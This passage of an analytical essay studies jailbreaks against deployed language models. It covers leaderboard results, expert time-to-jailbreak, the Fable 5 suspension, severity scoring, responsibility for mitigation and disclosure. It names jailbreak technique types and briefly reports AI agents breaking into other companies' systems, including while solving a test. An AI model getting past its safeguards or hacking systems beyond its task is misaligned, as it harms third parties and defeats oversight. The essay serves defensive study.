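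The second argument concerns encoded answers. Suppose a user might know any reversible code g, and a filter must block g(x) whenever it would block x. Any harmless text y could then be the coded form of some harmful text x, with y = g(x), so the filter would have to block everything or nothing. Real filters face a much weaker requirement, because the user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the whole conversation has the explanation as input. The argument is stronger against filters that read only the answer.

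Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with controls on who can use a model and monitoring of what each user does over time. A deployer may be well placed to do this, because it often has user accounts and knows how its product is normally used. It could send an outside filter a user's earlier requests along with the latest one, so that the filter might detect a pattern, though this would reduce the user's privacy somewhat. The filter still couldn't connect pieces that the same person had obtained from another company's model.

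## How well do deployed safeguards hold in 2026?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated that the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading commercial models in July 2026. It ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies, using each provider's ordinary paid service with whatever filters the provider runs there. The results therefore show the combined strength of training and filters, but not how much each contributes.

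### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them, such as a role-play or a document with gaps for the model to fill, can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 add something to an attack, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together.

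The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers tested each combination in stages. It had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others, before they ran it on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72. A universal jailbreak in this test may therefore work in only one domain and on only one model.

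| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

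Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. The share of combinations that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, although the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either. Random search and the expert tended to do best on the same models and domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

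Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote the published techniques, because they expected providers to have blocked widely circulated prompts. Many rewritten versions worked, as we would expect if blocking known prompts leaves the underlying weakness in place. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems resisted every combination, so a provider can stop a large class of attacks from reaching that weakness. They attribute this resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences at the two companies. That is plausible, since both companies' previous models also resisted every combination.

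A newer model isn't always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

### How much a score of zero proves

Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations doesn't mean that none exists. If a fraction p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing them every time would be

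(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when p is 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with as many as three working combinations in every thousand, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one by random search with FAR.AI's tools. Someone without those tools might pay more, and someone with a better method might pay less.

The test also left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers, which had defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. The leaderboard, which FAR.AI itself calls "a floor, not a clean bill of health", can therefore provide strong evidence that a system is weak but only moderate evidence that it is strong.

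Errors in judging the answers probably made the counts too low. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to score answers and checked it against people on 600 examples. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack with a true success rate of s would have a measured rate of about

0.764s + 0.023(1 − s).

If the judge's errors were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score only 76%, and an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, the judge missed about a third of successes, so even a perfect attack might fall short. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, because a detailed harmful answer is easier to recognise than a borderline one. Still, Grok 4.5's zero in biology is less reassuring than it looks. But the judge's errors are unlikely to explain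 the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks on one model and none on another.

Specialists did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant, and they cite the finding that strong models lose little ability when jailbroken. Many of the answers were therefore probably useful, but this doesn't establish how much they would help someone build a weapon.

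The ranking also does not penalize systems for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. This matters for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic set its filters to block many security questions that are probably harmless.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the companies that make them, measures how much time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its definition of one is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, since the jailbroken model's answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's experts had found such a jailbreak for every system they had tested.

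However, the times varied widely. The table draws on that report and on a talk by Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
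| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The newer of the two systems in the first row took about 40 times as long to break. The experts used a publicly known attack on the older system but had to invent one for the newer. They also had more experience by then, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But each figure comes from one team's work on one system, and Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". It also covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak in the first place. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the provider blocks it.

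The second row helps explain why reports about the same model can conflict. A company may protect the model well against requests about biological weapons, while users report jailbreaking it on other subjects in ten minutes. Filters that target one danger do little about the rest. The UK AI Security Institute adds that models may be easier to protect on subjects with few harmless uses, because a strict filter there inconveniences fewer people.

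Stronger models were not much harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies describes the trend as slightly positive and GPQA as a flawed measure of ability. The result supports the argument by Wei and colleagues that scale alone won't prevent jailbreaks.

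The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards. Differences in protection between subjects within a single model are better evidence for this than the weak correlation between protection and ability. The model's general ability is the same for every subject, whereas a weak correlation with ability can't show that effort is the cause.

Anthropic's account suggests progress since those tests. In June 2026, the company said that Fable 5's testers, who included the institute, had spent thousands of hours in total without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Their failure to find one doesn't show that none exists, but if the result held against attacks as determined as those in the earlier tests, it would end the institute's unbroken record.

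One company's strong safeguards do little to prevent misuse if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Cisco Talos analysed logs in which one attacker switched to an unprotected model after meeting resistance. But switching works only if the other model is capable enough. A model's safeguards matter much more when it has abilities that no other model has, which is why the US government took such an interest in Fable 5.

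### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The company described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, so its safeguards had to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

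This arrangement makes it possible to measure a jailbreak's effect unusually well. Suppose that Mythos 5 completes a share M of a set of hacking tasks, the best other widely available model completes W, and a jailbroken Fable 5 completes J. The share of Mythos 5's advantage that the jailbreak gives an attacker is then

(J − W) / (M − W).

For example, if M is 90%, W is 40% and J is 45%, the jailbreak has exposed only a tenth of the advantage. Comparing the two models is less useful for studying actual misuse, because Anthropic chose Mythos 5's users carefully, while anyone could use Fable 5.

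Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so Anthropic divided security requests into four categories in a later explanation of Fable 5's filters.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests of a company's systems, working attacks on software flaws | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
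| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Blocking part of the low-risk category creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Suppose a filter rates requests for danger from 0 to 100, real harm begins at 60, and the provider blocks everything rated 30 or above. If an attacker finds a disguise that lowers every rating by 20 points, requests that would have scored between 30 and 50 get through, but none of those is harmful. A harmful request that would have scored 60 now scores 40, and the filter still blocks it. A disguise that lowered ratings by 40 points would let some harmful requests through.

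A wider margin therefore makes a partial jailbreak more likely to unlock only fairly safe answers, but honest users also get more refusals. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier release, and it reports that many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

### The jailbreak report and the suspension

Fable 5 was available for three days before a jailbreak led to its suspension. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on 11 June after its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak exposed parts of Mythos that threatened national security. At least five other companies contacted officials.

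On 12 June, the government placed both models under export controls that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

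David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave a similar account in a public post. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, he wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. The article also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but adds that the evidence was unclear. If the officials were right, the government had a stronger reason to act quickly than Amazon's report alone suggests.

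Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

Anthropic disputed the severity of the jailbreak on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

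In a more detailed account at the end of June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also acknowledged that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic's view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. But she had received the report from Anthropic, and the public can't check her judgement against the full text.

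The exploit demonstration is the weakest point in Anthropic's case. The company described everything the technique had unlocked as routine defensive work, but its later list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5's filters should block. These positions are consistent if the demonstration was trivial, as the result with Haiku 4.5 suggests. But a filter that allows a trivial exploit might also allow a more serious one, and repeating Amazon's examples on weaker models doesn't test that.

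Both sides may be partly right. The safeguards let through something Anthropic meant them to block, but the attacker may have gained almost nothing from it. The government apparently cared about this failure because of what the underlying model could do. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as similar threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Measuring how much of Mythos 5's advantage the technique recovered on hard tasks would have helped settle the dispute.

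### What the repair changed

Anthropic responded with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement doesn't include a figure for the increase. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

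Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is more independent than the company's own tests, but only Anthropic's summary of it is public.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to jailbreaks in general. When Peng and colleagues repaired filters in this way, the repair worked much better on new examples of the same attack than on altered versions of it. FAR.AI's results are somewhat reassuring because its researchers tested Fable 5 with the new classifier in place, in the week of 13 July. But the results can't show how much the classifier helped, because FAR.AI didn't test the version from before the suspension.

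The repair may have prevented very little harm. When the filters block a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If so, someone who used the reported technique could still get much the same help, while honest programmers faced more interruptions. The new filter would be more valuable if it also stopped related attempts to reach abilities that only Mythos 5 has, but Anthropic has not published any measurement of that.

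The episode shows that a filter has the practical advantage of being quick to change. Anthropic needed less than three weeks, including negotiations with the government, to change what Fable 5 allowed, and it described no retraining of the underlying model.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale gives each jailbreak four scores.

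| Score | Low when | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | It is already public |

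The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can then raise the level, for instance if a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly or becomes worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is used. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0 today.

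The scale improves on a success rate, which counts every unwanted answer as equally bad. It distinguishes a jailbreak that produces a well-known fact from one that produces a new attack, and a technique that anyone can copy from one that took an expert months.

But the result depends heavily on which tools a reviewer chooses for comparison. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak would be at level 0 even if it were easy to use and widely known. Anthropic argued something close to this during the dispute, and it helped write the scale. A government would not give the score much weight unless an outside body chose the tools for comparison.

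Scoring a jailbreak by the extra risk it adds also causes a problem when several companies offer similar abilities. Once a poorly protected model can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a well-protected model may score close to zero. That is a fair estimate of the extra risk from that one jailbreak, but if every company used it to decide what to repair, each could point to the others' models and leave its own weakness in place.

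The scale also defines breadth differently from FAR.AI. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while FAR.AI counts successes on a fixed set of requests. Two statements that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 may therefore rule out different kinds of jailbreak.

### The pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

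The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pre-training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The training delay is provisionally set to end in January 2027, while how long the release pause lasts depends on the classifiers.

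The pause is compatible with Fable 5's good results in July. A filter that misses one attack in a thousand may be acceptable when a successful attacker gains little, but not when the model can do much more damage. If each successful attack does ten times the harm, the success rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected harm the same. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say how the company measured the shortfall or what result would end the pause.

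Delaying a product is costly, so the company's stated concern is more credible than a general promise about safety. But the decision covers only new models, and customers can still use the existing ones with their current filters.

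## Who should be responsible for mitigation?

Anthropic paused its releases because its classifiers weren't good enough, which implies that preventing misuse is the provider's job. Other leading companies accept at least part of that job. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all acknowledged that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for releasing these models depends on blocking requests for such help and on preventing theft of the parameters, since a thief could run the model without filters. People disagree about how much further the provider's responsibility extends and how much belongs to the companies that build on its models.

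### Providers can protect everyone at once

One reason to make providers responsible is that only they can retrain a closed model or read its internal activity. A provider's repair also reaches every product built on the model, whereas an attacker blocked by one deployer's repair can try another deployer's product. The argument also assumes that a company that profits from a model has a moral duty to prevent serious harm when it can do so at a reasonable cost.

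The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou et al., 2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and on what people prefer, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to get around them. A hard limit doesn't depend on who is asking, so a provider can enforce it without knowing much about the user.

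The argument is weaker when the right answer depends on who is asking, because safeguards that a provider applies to everyone also restrict legitimate users. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after a commercial model refused to help investigate the company's breach in July 2026. Hugging Face said that the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers, but that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, points out that a provider's policy can make a model unavailable just when a customer needs it. Running a model locally avoids this problem, but the operator then has to isolate the model and control its access to secrets.

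### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model. Their reason is that the same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on how someone uses it. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a malicious web page. If the attacker keeps that page from the model, the model can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

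They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore still aid disinformation by accurately summarising real news for someone who added the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful regardless of how they are used. They also describe jailbreaks as "potentially fixable" and focus their argument on misuse that doesn't require one. The essay therefore gives providers little reason to stop mitigating jailbreaks, though it does give good reason to doubt that refusals can prevent all misuse.

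The argument does not automatically make the deployer responsible either. In their view, the best defence against phishing is to scan emails and block known malicious addresses, which is mostly the work of email and browser companies. A deployer usually knows its users better than the provider does, but it may know nothing about the web page linked in a customer's email, and sometimes the deployer is the one doing the phishing.

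Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the dispute is mainly about how many there are. They argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helps a bioterrorist, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be general. Anthropic's filters show that a provider can block many openly dangerous requests while refusing very little ordinary traffic. But few ordinary users ask about advanced biology, so a low overall refusal rate doesn't show that the filters can separate a bioterrorist's general questions from a biologist's.

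Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less trusting of AI companies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that companies should be liable for what their AI agents do. They were responding to agents that broke into other companies' systems without any user asking them to, so their position doesn't settle who should be responsible for a jailbreak.

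### Dividing the duty by type of harm

Responsibility could instead depend on the type of harm. The provider would prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and each deployer would enforce its own product's rules, such as a ban on gambling tips in a homework service. This division assumes that a strict rule against catastrophic misuse is right for nearly all products, and that a single failure in any of them could be disastrous. It also assumes that other rules vary by product and that breaking one does limited damage.

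*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar split in how people assess safety. Engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models usually assess what a model could do in any context, such as whether it could explain how to make a bomb. A provider is better placed to assess these general capabilities, and a deployer to assess a particular use.

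Deployers bear more of the responsibility than it may seem, because the software around a model can add to its abilities. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes this software, known as a harness, as just as important as the model. The harness connects the model to users and to tools such as web search. After the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model, open-source developers rushed to build harnesses that could steer other models towards similar abilities. A provider that tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what a deployer's product can do.

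Fraud and everyday hacking don't fit the division well. They can do serious damage, but whether a request is fraudulent usually depends on context, and an honest deployer's rules can't stop a fraudster who goes directly to the provider.

### Filters that only hide an ability

Some critics think the choice between providers' and deployers' filters misses the main problem, which is that a filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model. They expect that an attacker will sooner or later get past the filter or obtain the model's parameters. They think developers should instead avoid training the ability in, or release the model in stages so that others have time to prepare.

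In April 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called limited releases a business model and "not a safety policy", and wrote that in cybersecurity they give a false impression of control. In June, after the government's order against Fable 5, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that every guardrail so far had been either too restrictive or too permissive. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he wrote that society must either curtail language models until a better technology exists or live with the consequences.

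Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, raised a related worry in the *Financial Times* that September. According to Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Wolf warned that developers were only adding layers of defence around a rotten core. But he was writing about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face while trying to solve a test, and he worried that the models never judged hacking or deception to be unacceptable. That calls for better alignment more than for removing the ability to hack. Wolf also wanted the AI community to build open-weight models for defence, which would need much of the same hacking skill.

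People who agree that filters leave a model's dangerous abilities in place can still want different remedies. Delangue, whose company distributes open models, rejects limited release as a safety measure. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends releasing open models in stages because a release cannot be undone. Thinking Machines, which develops open models, is also studying whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

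The case for leaving dangerous abilities out of a model depends on being able to separate them from useful ones. Removing data worked well for specialised biology in small models, but reversed only a small part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking. A developer that can't separate the two has to choose between a less useful model and a delay. A delay helps only if defenders can use the time. Anthropic, responding to an open letter in favour of open weights, worries about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

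A filter that stops most attackers and slows the rest prevents some harm, even if it can't block access to a dangerous ability forever. The claim that attackers will eventually succeed is therefore also a weak reason to give up filters.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A principle from law and economics helps to compare these positions. It gives responsibility for a harm to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. The cost includes legitimate uses that a precaution blocks, as well as the money spent on it. If party i's precaution costs cᵢ and leaves a probability pᵢ of a harm of size H, the total cost to society is

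Tᵢ = cᵢ + pᵢH.

The party that can mitigate jailbreaks at the lowest total cost should be responsible for doing so, as long as that cost is lower than the cost of doing nothing.

Suppose one provider supplies 1,000 deployers. The table gives invented annual totals for two harms. Each total is written as the cost of the precaution plus the expected harm that remains.

| Harm | Nobody acts | Provider acts | Deployers act |
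|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | $100 million | $5 million + $10 million = $15 million | $50 million + $40 million = $90 million |
| Gambling tips in one homework service | $1 million | $3 million + $0.1 million = $3.1 million | $0.05 million + $0.2 million = $0.25 million |

The provider can prevent weapons misuse more easily than deployers can, because one filter replaces a thousand separate ones and attackers can't get around it by finding a careless deployer. For gambling tips, the burden of a rule covering all the provider's customers outweighs the harm, while the homework service can easily solve the problem. Two parties should both act if the second precaution prevents enough harm to outweigh its burden.

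When people use a closed model through the provider's own interface, the provider can usually prevent misuse most easily, because it controls the model and filters and holds the account records. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding misuse in those records afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at the attack that followed. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some users. An email service may still be able to stop phishing more easily than the model provider can.

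If the same model runs inside a deployer's product, the provider can still prevent catastrophic misuse most easily, but the deployer knows its users and decides which tools and data the model can reach. A bank can limit what its chatbot may do with an account far more easily than a provider can anticipate every bank's rules. The bank keeps this duty even if it buys an outside filter, because it still chooses what the filter checks and what happens when the filter misses something. Both companies may hold part of the evidence of fraud or hacking: the deployer might notice one customer's odd requests, and the provider might notice the same pattern in several products. Their contract should therefore set out when they can share such information and how they will protect users' privacy.

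With an open-weight model, the easiest time to act is before release, while the developer can still filter the training data, test the model and decide whether to publish it. After release, companies that host the model for others can filter and monitor its use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the least-cost avoider principle to argue that every host, whether its models are open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. When people run the model on their own machines, preventing harm depends on whoever controls a later step, such as a supplier of laboratory materials.

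How much a developer should do before release depends on how much risk its model adds beyond the tools people already have. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor considered this added risk low for open models that find software flaws, but substantial for models that create intimate images of people without their consent. The first estimate may no longer hold, since both acknowledged in 2026 that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in cybersecurity.

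The party that can mitigate misuse most cheaply need not be the one that pays for the work. For instance, a levy on providers could fund defences that other organisations run. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that developers have a moral duty to pay part of what misuse costs society, because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to enforce this.

### What current rules ask

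Existing rules mainly address the developers of the strongest models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes two of these rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

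These provisions fit the view that catastrophic misuse is the provider's responsibility. But the passage from the Californian law calls for developers to describe their own thresholds and sets none itself, so the protection depends heavily on what each company writes.

The companies' own policies vary. All 12 that METR had counted by December 2025 promised safeguards on deployed models, and nine included conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's threshold for high biological and chemical risk is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta's is whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta's wording, like Anthropic's severity scale, might let a company excuse itself by pointing to a competitor's model, whereas OpenAI's fixed baseline does not.

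A threshold for the model also doesn't show how well a particular product is protected. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report on each major form of deployment separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also asks them to report how often safeguards flag harmless requests, which the least-cost test needs to include. It proposes special access for vetted scientists whose legitimate work a strict filter would hinder, with extra oversight if the provider relaxes the model's restrictions.

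US federal policy changed abruptly in June 2026. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, recounts that the White House chose a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, ruled out mandatory licensing, and ten days later used export controls against Fable 5. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both interventions put the burden on the provider, but when a voluntary review is followed by an emergency order, a company has little idea in advance which jailbreaks it must prevent.

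### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address it gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

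Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after it has been fixed. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Since some jailbreaks transfer between models, such an agreement could leave other providers' users exposed.

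Anthropic's newer scheme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking on Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Google says it doesn't use such programmes because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a provider can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because filters retrained on one example have stopped most similar attacks without removing the underlying weakness. A jailbreak report is therefore useful even when a full repair would take years.

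Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered, because a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by also treating the failure to accept reports as evidence of negligence.

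Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish the criteria they use to judge severity, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want researchers to be free to notify governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same process.

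The proposal draws partly on the writers' experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the problem well, but his organisation could also gain from a larger role for outside testers. A clearing house would hold a collection of unrepaired jailbreaks, which would be valuable to thieves. Companies would also have to give the clearing house enough technical detail to confirm that a repair worked.

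Deployers need a way to receive reports too. If a jailbreak causes damage because a product gave the model too much access, the deployer can fix that product sooner than the provider can retrain the model. For open-weight models, a waiting period before publishing a jailbreak gives less protection, because old copies stay unrepaired. A confidential report can still help hosts update their filters, and it gives the developer evidence to consider before releasing the next model.
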